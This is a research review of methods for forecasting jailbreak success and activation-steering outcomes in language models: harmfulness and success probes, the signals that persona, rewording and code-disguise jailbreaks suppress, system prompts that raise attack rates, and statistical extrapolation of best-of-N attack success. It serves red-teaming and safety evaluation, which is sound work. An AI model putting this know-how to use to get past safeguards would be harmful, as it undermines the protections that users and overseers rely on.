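*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) separates three properties that a safety probe might predict. H is 1 if the underlying request is harmful, W is 1 if the prompt contains a jailbreak, and Y is 1 if a particular model gives a harmful answer.

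| Prompt | H | W | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for a fake fundraising page, which the model refuses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same request inside a role-play, which the model refuses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same request inside a role-play, which the model fulfils | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A request for a cake recipe inside the same role-play | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only Y depends on the model, so only Y can measure susceptibility. Even then, a tester has to check that the model refuses the plain request.

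Many safety probes are built for H or W. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that use little compute to detect harmful content, such as content about chemical or biological weapons. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) distinguishes jailbreak prompts from benign ones but explicitly does not address whether the jailbreaks work.

Even these targets are harder to predict on unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to separate several kinds of malicious prompts from benign ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can often label a prompt correctly just by recognising its source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracies above 98%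 on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that appending a short classification suffix to the prompt partly remedies the problem. For a Llama model, the suffix raised the AUROC on two of the hardest held-out datasets from about 0.80 to 0.91.

### A harmfulness score that ranks successes last

Luo and colleagues tested whether a score for H could substitute for Y. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreak templates from five families. The number of harmful answers rose from 5 to 27. Before each answer, they computed a harmfulness score from the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others.

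The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.803 when both were in templates. Its AUROC for predicting which of the 100 jailbreaks would succeed was 0.220, so it usually ranked successful attacks below failed ones. A filter set to block about 6% of harmless prompts would have stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. That is still better than blocking 6% of prompts at random, which would stop one or two of the 27.

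An AUROC of 0.220 is informative, because the same score reversed would have an AUROC of 0.780. The model's refusals may depend partly on the signal that the score measures, in which case a harmful request with a low score would be close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. But a tester could use the reversed score only on requests already known to be harmful, since harmless prompts also get low scores. It also would not work on every model, since the equivalent score on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.470, which is close to chance.

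What a probe detects also depends on which token's activations it reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations similar to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The end of the prompt is therefore a more promising place to detect whether a jailbreak will succeed.

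### Probes for success, with and without the attack type

In a study first posted in November 2024 and since revised, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on Y using activations at the last token of the prompt. They made 10,800 attempts using 300 requests and 35 attack types. Pairing every request with every attack type gives 10,500 prompts, so the other 300 attempts may be the plain requests. They ran the prompts on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After balancing successes and failures, they used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing, with every attack type in both sets.

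The probes predicted jailbreak success with more than 80% accuracy on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. Small neural networks did only modestly better than linear probes.

A probe could reach this level just by recognising the attack type. Suppose that each of the 35 types is tried on 300 requests, and that 5 types succeed 40% of the time and the other 30 succeed 4% of the time, which is in the range that Kirch and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The strong types produce 600 successes and the weak ones 360. To balance the classes, a tester keeps a random 960 of the 9,540 failures, and about 870 of those come from the weak types. A probe that predicts success for every strong attack and failure for every weak one is right about 1,470 times in 1,920, or 77%, even though it can't distinguish between requests that use the same attack.

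Kirch and colleagues tested whether probes generalize to new types of attack by holding out each of the ten most successful types in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out type was typically below 70%, many probes did worse than guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Testers would therefore have little reason to trust the forecasts of a probe trained on known attacks when they face a new type.

Some of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the ranking. A threshold that suits the training attacks can be badly placed for a new attack, even if the probe still scores successful prompts higher than failed ones. This happened to the harmfulness score of Luo and colleagues when they applied it to WildJailbreak, a public collection of more varied jailbreaks. Its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while its F1 at the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Kirch and colleagues report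 accuracy, which doesn't separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.

Random variation between runs also limits any probe that reads only the prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), three models each received one fixed jailbreak prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, and each sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Probes on the first few tokens of the reply could often predict whether a particular run would comply.

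### One mechanism or several

If all jailbreaks worked by changing the same internal signal, a probe that learned that signal from some attacks should work on the rest. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) offers a possible reason for the poor transfer. It measures how strongly successful jailbreak prompts activate two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, one for harmfulness and one for refusal.

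| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | present | suppressed |
| Rewording the request | suppressed | present |
| Disguising the request as code | suppressed | suppressed |

A probe trained on persona attacks might learn to predict success when the refusal signal is weak. It would then wrongly predict failure for successful rewordings, in which the refusal signal is present. This explanation is untested, because Chua and colleagues examined only one attack of each type and did not train a probe to predict success.

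*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. For each type, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They subtracted this average from the model's activations while it processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of other types. On average, no more than 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57–71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size.

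Both results can be true. Failed and successful jailbreaks may share an effect on the activations, and undoing that effect may restore refusals, but an effect present in both groups can't distinguish them. Ball and colleagues also found no clear relation between how much a type of jailbreak weakened the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded.

Ministral 8B was the exception in the study by Kirch and colleagues, with probes that transferred consistently better to held-out attacks. The researchers say it had no explicit safety fine-tuning, and the median attack succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with 2–10% for the other four models. Perhaps there was little refusal behaviour for the attacks to overcome, so success depended mostly on the request, which stays the same across attacks. The Mistral model that Luo and colleagues tested behaved this way, complying with 68 of 100 harmful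 requests when asked plainly and 70 when they used a jailbreak.

If this explanation is right, the better transfer is not evidence that susceptibility is easier to predict on weakly trained models. In these labels, a jailbreak counts as a success even when the model would have fulfilled the request without it.

### Better transfer between similar templates

Luo and colleagues also trained a probe directly on Y, using the same internal features as their harmfulness score. They kept all versions of a request on the same side of each split. On the 100 harmful requests in templates, the probe had an AUROC of 0.930. Ranking the prompts by the success rate of their template family would give only about 0.77, so the probe's predictions relied on more than the family. When they held out a whole family, the AUROC was still 0.875 (interval 0.800 to 0.939).

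This is much better than the transfer that Kirch and colleagues found, but the test was easier. All five families are templates placed around a request, so a held-out family may resemble the others more than one of the 35 attack types resembles the rest. There were also only 27 successes, 21 of them from two families. A second automated judge accepted only 14 of the 27, and using its labels lowered the main AUROC from 0.930 to 0.883. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their probe would transfer to different kinds of attack.

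The result on WildJailbreak is probably closer to what a tester should expect from varied prompts. Of 350 prompts, 133 succeeded, and a probe on the activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.725. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.651. The interval for the difference ran from 0.016 to 0.139, so the activations seem to add some predictive information beyond the text, but possibly very little.

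### Fifty requests under six system prompts

The highest scores for predicting jailbreak success come from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. The new system prompts described a personality or a job and were not meant to affect safety. But one attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. A forecast of which jailbreaks will succeed may therefore become inaccurate when a developer changes the system prompt.

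For their main probe, Park and colleagues used 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 13B, with one attack method. They ran each request under the default system prompt and five personalities, which gave 300 examples. The published success rates imply that 56 of these attacks succeeded. A linear probe on the last token before the reply predicted success with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer.

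They obtained this score by stratified five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five parts with equal shares of successes and tests on each part after training on the other four. They do not report keeping the six versions of a request in the same part. If they divided the examples at random, then for a typical test example, four of the five other versions of the request were in the training set. In that case, the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts the outcome for a new combination of a request and a system prompt that both appeared in its training data, not how well it would do on a new request.

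Such combinations can be easy to predict. Ranking the examples by the success rate of their system prompt alone gives an AUROC of 0.67. Suppose that some requests were also consistently easier than others, so that any request that succeeded under one system prompt succeeded under every system prompt with a higher success rate. Knowing how easy each request was and how permissive each system prompt was would then give an AUROC of 1. Real outcomes are unlikely to be this orderly, but a probe could get much of the way to 0.97 by recognising requests from its training data.

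Park and colleagues also applied the probe to 15 system prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor. The AUROC fell to 0.890. This is good evidence that the probe works with unfamiliar system prompts, but the requests were apparently the same 50. The probe might also work on new requests, as Luo and colleagues' probe did, but testing this would require splitting the data by request. The study used only one attack method, so its results also don't show whether the probe would transfer to other attacks.

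### Forecasting a model instead of an input

A developer may only need to know which of many models is easiest to jailbreak. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict a model's overall attack success rate from its answers to a few prompts. They collected the answers of 79 models to 2,622 prompts in eleven harmful categories and one harmless one. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to map the models so that those with similar answers were close together. To predict the attack success rate for a new model, they place it on the map using its answers to a small sample of prompts, then use the known rates of nearby models.

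With the map, answers to prompts in one category also helped predict success rates in the others, and harmless prompts were about as predictive as those from a typical harmful category. This suggests that the map reflects a model's general tendency to comply more than its weakness on a particular subject.

Helm and colleagues repeatedly split the models into 50 with known success rates and 29 to predict. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases. With 50 prompts per new model, 98% fewer than the full set, they identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. This forecast gave 84% of the weight to the new model's success rate on the 50 prompts and the rest to the map. The map was most useful with five prompts or fewer, when a directly measured success rate is very noisy.

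Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not help a tester choose which prompts to try, because it is an average for the whole model. A forecast for a category of prompts can't rank the prompts within it either. A probe like the one Kirch and colleagues trained can rank prompts for one model, but training it requires hundreds of labelled jailbreak successes and failures from that model.

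## Which inputs respond to activation steering

Unlike a jailbreak, which an attacker can word in many ways, activation steering adds the same vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Yet the same vector can make the intended answer more likely on one question and less likely on another.

### The effect of a vector on one input

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, gives an example from a test of short-sightedness. The question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target behaviour is to take the 10 dollars. Braun runs the question twice, once with the letter of the short-sighted answer added at the end and once with the other letter, and records the activations at that letter. The steering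 vector is the average difference over n questions:

w = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where a(x, y) is the list of activations for question x with answer y, y⁺ is the target answer and y⁻ the other one. Braun used 250 questions per vector and took the activations from layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat. To steer the model on a new question, Braun adds αw to its activations at the same layer, usually with a strength α of 1.

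The effect on one input is the change in the gap between the two answers' logits:

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Δm(x) = m(x) with steering − m(x) without steering

An input moves the wrong way if Δm is negative, meaning that steering towards the target answer made that answer less likely relative to the other one.

Steering can also move the model in the intended direction on an input without flipping its answer. In the threshold model, Δm is the push, and the answer flips only if the push exceeds the margin. Measuring Δm takes one run with steering and one without, and neither samples words at random, so these labels have almost none of the sampling noise that limits predictors of jailbreaks and misleading hints.

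In a simple theory of steering, Δm would not vary at all. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the effect on the assumption that activations are a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the probability of a concept depends on the activations only through its own direction. The result is

log-odds with steering = log-odds without steering + kα

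where k is the same for every input. The clean margin would then predict every flip. No input could move the wrong way unless they all did.

### Wrong-way inputs

Real models behave differently. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which test for a personality trait or an attitude. They tried seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the effect as the slope of m against strength. In every dataset the slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative, meaning that steering moved m the wrong way. In several datasets this happened on almost half the inputs.

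*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for Llama 2 on 36 datasets. The vectors came from seven types of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Vectors from every type raised the log-odds of the target answer on average, but lowered them on 29–43% of test inputs, depending on the type. For individual datasets, the share of inputs on which they fell ranged from 3% to 50%.

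A third of inputs can move the wrong way even if they are not a special kind of input. If the effects in a dataset are normally distributed with a standard deviation twice their mean, 31% of them fall below zero. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of all inputs the wrong way. The count also treats a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 3. But some of the datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, including the short-sightedness dataset, do seem to contain two groups of inputs, because the slopes form two separate clusters.

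Part of the variation comes from which letter or word stands for the target answer, which a tester can see in the prompt. Suppose a vector shifts the log-odds of the target answer by +3 when it is option B and by −1 when it is option A. If the two positions are equally common, the average effect is +1, but half the inputs move the wrong way, and the target's position predicts which ones. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind in many datasets, although they had balanced the positions when they computed the vectors. In some datasets, the target's position and whether it was "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variance between inputs, but in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

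A forecaster can use this bias to rank individual inputs before any steering. The bias has to be measured separately for each dataset, since some vectors worked better towards A and others towards B. It also doesn't apply to free-form requests, which have no lettered options. Tan and colleagues report explained variance but no score on held-out inputs, so it is unclear how well position would classify new questions.

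An input that one vector steers the wrong way may not be steered the wrong way by another vector for the same behaviour. Braun compared the vectors from the seven prompt types. Averaged over a dataset, their effects were highly correlated, above 0.8 for many pairs. On individual inputs the correlations were much more mixed, and vectors from prompts with five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. A tester can therefore expect a behaviour that is hard to steer with one vector to be hard to steer with another, but should treat a list of responsive inputs as specific to the vector that produced it.

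### Agreement among the training examples

Most attempts at forecasting deal with whole concepts and ask whether a vector will work on average. Braun's main predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences it was computed from:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(w, dᵢ), with dᵢ = a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Agreement is 1 if every question produces the same difference. If 250 questions produce differences of equal length that are all at right angles to each other, agreement is 1/√250, or about 0.06, and the average doesn't represent any of them well.

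Among the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer wrong-way inputs. The link with effect size follows partly from how w is calculated. The length of w equals the average of each difference's length times its cosine with w, so differences that agree produce a longer vector, which has a larger effect at the same strength. The link with wrong-way inputs is better evidence, because lengthening a vector should make its effects larger without changing their signs.

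When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, agreement rose, but steering worked no better overall. The added text may itself have made the differences look alike, since the same instructions precede every question. Agreement is therefore probably a poor way to choose between kinds of prompt, though it is probably a fair way to compare concepts when all the vectors come from the same kind.

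Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test on six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They computed the predictors on half of each dataset and measured the effect of steering on the other half. Besides agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |w|² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activations with the target answer and with the other answer. A high ratio means that the two averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

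| Predictor | Correlation with steering effect, range over six models | Correlation after removing differences between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many directions the differences vary in) | 0.16–0.39 | 0.07 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing concepts, because both the predictors and the effect of steering vary by layer. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variance, which is enough to decide which concepts to try.

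Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a concept. In these activations, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the average difference misses the concept's true direction. They point out that their evidence is correlational and that an unknown third factor could be responsible.

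### Concepts the model can already read out

A vector can separate two sets of activations perfectly and still fail to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that classified a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of a model, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 pairs of model and concept in which the vectors detected the concept well but steered the model away from it. It also shows how to identify such vectors without generating text, by measuring how steering changes the activations in later layers.

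Billa's alternative predictor is linear accessibility. A model normally turns activations into scores for each possible next token only after its last layer. Billa applies the same final step to the activations at an earlier layer ℓ and checks whether the correct token already comes out on top:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top token at layer ℓ is correct

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France". If half the prompts about a concept give the correct token at layer 20, the concept's accessibility at that layer is 0.5. The calculation requires one run per prompt and a little extra arithmetic, but no training.

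The rationale is that steering changes the output only through that final step. A vector should therefore raise the target token's probability if the final step translates it into a higher score for that token rather than for unrelated tokens. Billa tested this on 24 concepts, such as which continent a place is in, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. On five models, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest rise in probability that steering produced.

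Much of that correlation comes from concepts with an accessibility near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, although it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three other models. These figures come from few concepts (13 for Qwen 7B and 14 for Llama 8B). The correlation also holds only among concepts that share a format. When Billa compared concepts that differed in their prompts and number of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not significant.

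Some accessible concepts did not respond either. A gender concept had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, but that explanation seems incomplete because the probability still had plenty of room to rise.

Accessibility is more convincing as a way to choose the layer. Billa added a vector for "Paris" to Gemma 2 2B's activations on prompts whose answer was London. Adding it at layer 22, where accessibility was 0.20, made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The vector had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network, where accessibility was zero.

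Accessibility can be measured for each prompt by checking whether the top token at a given layer is correct, so Billa could in principle have used it to rank prompts. It varies a great deal within a concept. At the best layer, between 47% and 95% of the prompts that Gemma answered correctly were accessible, compared with 0–17% of those it got wrong. Nobody has tested whether accessible prompts respond more to steering, and it isn't clear whether they would. A prompt with a clearly accessible answer might be easier to steer because the concept is well represented, or harder because the model assigns a higher probability to its original answer.

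The type of concept can also be used to predict roughly how well steering will work, without any measurement. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards personality traits scored 90.8 on average, slightly above the 87.9 for a written instruction. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and an instruction 89.1. The paper suggests this is because a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply detailed knowledge about a person.

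### Three outcomes and 1.4 million steered replies

A forecast of whether a single prompt will resist steering also has to specify the steering strength. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. Almost all of these responded at a strength of 8, but the replies often became incoherent or drifted off the subject.

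*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) sorts steered replies into three classes. A reply is understeered if it answers the prompt without showing the concept, successful if it shows the concept and still answers the prompt, and oversteered if it no longer makes sense as an answer. For example, if the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is emojis, an ordinary definition is understeered, a definition with an emoji is successful, and a string of emojis is oversteered.

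Their dataset, ASTEER, covers 150 concepts, from writing in capital letters to adopting the persona of a lawyer. They tested each concept with the same 50 prompts on three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They used difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and vectors taken from trained probes at 18, which produced about 1.4 million replies. GPT-5-nano labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fan and colleagues left out concept-prompt pairs in which the unsteered reply already showed the concept, so the successes are due to steering.

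Only 11–23% of the replies were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. As steering strength increased, the success rate first rose, then fell as incoherent replies became more common. Concepts about surface form, such as punctuation, were harder to steer towards than concepts about tone or persona.

Their predictor, SteerBoost, needs the first six tokens of the steered reply. It then runs the model over the same text without steering and compares the two sets of activations at several layers. Because the text is identical, any difference between them comes from the vector. Two of the most informative measurements are

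cos(h′, w) and cos(h′ − h, w)

where h′ and h are the activations with and without steering. The first shows how closely the steered activations line up with the vector, and the second how much of the change still points along it after passing through further layers. SteerBoost combines these with other measurements, the strength and the length of the vector in a boosted-tree classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

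SteerBoost is useful for stopping an unsuccessful steering attempt long before the reply is finished, because more than 75% of the predictive weight came from the first two tokens. It cannot select prompts in advance, because it relies on measurements made after steering begins.

Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. A rule that always guesses the same class can score at most 0.33. With difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new prompts for concepts seen in training. For 30 unseen concepts, it scored 0.69, 0.70 and 0.72 on the three models, which the paper summarises as about 0.72. Oversteering was the easiest class to recognise, with a recall of 87–93%. SteerBoost mistook 20–37% of the successes for understeering.

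### How much of the score depends on the prompt

Outcomes in ASTEER varied less between prompts than between concepts, so a classifier could do well by learning how each concept responds at each strength and ignoring the prompt. Fan and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the strength and the length of the vector. They did this to compare groups of features, but it also tests how well a classifier can do without the prompt. Neither number depends on the prompt, so for a given vector and strength the classifier makes the same prediction for all 50 prompts. The length can also identify the concept if it appeared in training.

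| Model | Seen concepts: strength and length only | Seen concepts: all features | Unseen concepts: strength and length only | Unseen concepts: all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

(Macro-F1 with difference-of-means vectors.)

On seen concepts, a classifier with no information about the prompt achieves most of the full classifier's score. For Llama it comes within two points, and with vectors taken from probes it outscores the full classifier, 0.71 to 0.68. A classifier can therefore reach a macro-F1 of 0.80 with very little ability to tell one prompt from another.

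The gaps of 10 and 13 points for Qwen and Gemma may come from the prompts, but the activations also carry more information about the concept than the length of its vector does, which could also explain the gaps. The larger gaps on unseen concepts have the same problem, because there the length can no longer identify the concept and the activations may show how its vector works in general. The seen-concept scores are also based on only five held-out prompts per concept.

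Fan and colleagues also used SteerBoost to search for a strength that works on each prompt. SteerBoost ranks all the strengths, and the search tries up to 20 in order until one succeeds. The search found a working strength for about 98% of the prompt-concept pairs for which an exhaustive search could find one, and generated only 11% as many tokens. It clearly beat using the single strength that had worked best for the same concept in training. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt either, because the search had up to 20 attempts instead of one.

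No score in the study compares prompts within a single concept at a single strength, though the ASTEER labels would allow it. A researcher could fix the concept and strength, compute the AUROC for ranking prompts where steering succeeded above those where it did not, and average it over all concepts and strengths. A classifier that ignored the prompt would score exactly 0.5 on this measure.

### Side effects forecast from unsteered text

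Steering towards one behaviour often changes others, and researchers can forecast these side effects before any steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards each of about 50 behaviours and measured the effects on a set of 67 behaviours. A judge model scored the replies to 96 prompts from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a typical size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

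Developers sometimes check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This can't work in general, because the similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the behaviour pairs where both were significant.

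Ong and colleagues instead predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, W is a table of weights that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer, and rⱼ is a probe for behaviour j at the later layer. They fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones.

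Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Predicting the full ranking was harder. For behaviours held out from the forecast, predicted and measured side effects had average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. The measurements had split-half reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.91, so noise in them accounts for little of the shortfall. A simpler rule identified the largest effects more accurately than the formula did. It used each behaviour's average change in earlier measurements, because some behaviours change easily whatever the model is steered towards.

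A developer can use these forecasts to learn that a vector for concise answers may also weaken refusals, but not to learn on which requests. Each measured effect is an average over all the prompts. The formula has no term for the prompt, so it predicts the same effect for every input.

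## Trying a few attacks to forecast many

A tester who can run a manipulation can try it a few times and extrapolate, rather than infer susceptibility from an input's wording, the model's uncertainty or its activations. These trials need no labelled training set, and they test the exact model, input and manipulation in question. However, they reveal little about inputs on which the manipulation rarely works.

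### From n trials to N more

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on a certain request with an unknown probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The tester needs a prior, an assumption about which values of p are likely before any trial. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

With a = b = 1, every value of p is equally likely. With a well below 1, much of the probability lies close to zero.

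If k of n trials succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying this by the prior just adds the exponents, so the updated distribution, or posterior, is another Beta with a′ = a + k and b′ = b + n − k. The chance that N further attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, averaged over the posterior. This adds N to the second exponent, which gives

P(at least one success in N more attempts) = 1 − B(a′, b′ + N) / B(a′, b′)

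where B(x, y), the beta function, is the area under p^(x−1) × (1 − p)^(y−1) between 0 and 1.

| Successes in 20 trials | Forecast for 100 more attempts, Beta(1, 1) prior | Forecast for 100 more attempts, Beta(0.1, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 16% |
| 1 | 97% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the uniform prior gives a posterior of Beta(1, 21), and the ratio of beta functions simplifies to 21/121. The other prior gives Beta(0.1, 21). The tester saw the same 20 failures in both cases, so the gap between 83% and 16% comes entirely from the prior. The best evidence for choosing a prior is how the attack did on other requests. The choice hardly matters once the tester has seen three successes.

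The attack success rate at N attempts is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. This measure suits jailbreaks, where one success is enough. For a misleading hint, the chance of a flip on a single run is usually more relevant. The posterior gives this chance as a′/(a′ + b′), which is 4.5% or 0.5% in the first row. The tester must still subtract the rate at which flips occur without the hint.

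### A prior fitted to other requests

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit the prior to data. They tested 159 harmful requests on 12 combinations of three existing attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination, drew 100 of these at random to serve as the trials, and used the full set to find the true success rate at 1,000 attempts.

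Their fit chooses the a and b that make the observed success counts most probable. For a request with k successes in n trials, that probability is proportional to B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b), and the fit maximises the product over all requests. Under a Beta prior, the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). The main forecast therefore takes the success rate observed at n attempts, written ASR(n), and extends it:

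ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the unbroken 40% should shrink to 16% after 1,000.

The forecasts differed from the true rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request with no success in 100 trials as unbreakable. The fitted method's largest error was 6 points, and its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. Even with only ten trials on each of 80 requests, its average error was about 3 points.

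These are forecasts for the whole set. The fitted priors also imply a forecast for each request, but Feng and colleagues don't report testing those. If one of the judges labels 20 attempts on a request to GPT-4.1 mini as failures, the priors imply a 25%, 47% or 80% chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed, depending on which of the three attacks is used. But for a given attack, all requests with no successes in 20 attempts get the same forecast, so the forecasts can't be used to rank them.

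### Requests that never yield

Forecasts for a large number of attempts, N, depend mostly on the requests with the smallest success rates. A request that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row, while one that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts has a 99% chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why the chance that all N attempts fail drops exponentially for any one request, but the average over many requests often drops much more slowly, as a power of N. The paper proves that this happens when the density of success rates near zero follows a power law. Llama 3 8B did not show the pattern because every request in the test eventually succeeded, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the drop in the average.

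A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Only a controls its shape near zero, but both parameters also have to fit the rest of the requests. The distribution can have peaks at both ends, but it gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. Suppose that an attack never works on half of the requests and works 90% of the time on the other half. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a = 0.10 and b = 0.12. It predicts that the attack will succeed on 73% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, when the true share is 50%. Starting from the observed rate at 100 attempts, as Feng and colleagues do, lowers the forecast only to 60%.

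The assumption that success rates follow a Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. They attribute the failures partly to an excess of requests with success rates near 0 or 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes one group of requests that succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely succeed, and concludes that a single Beta cannot represent them. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a separate share π of requests that never succeed, so that the overall success rate levels off at 1 − π. This is sensible, but π is hard to estimate because a few hundred trials can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

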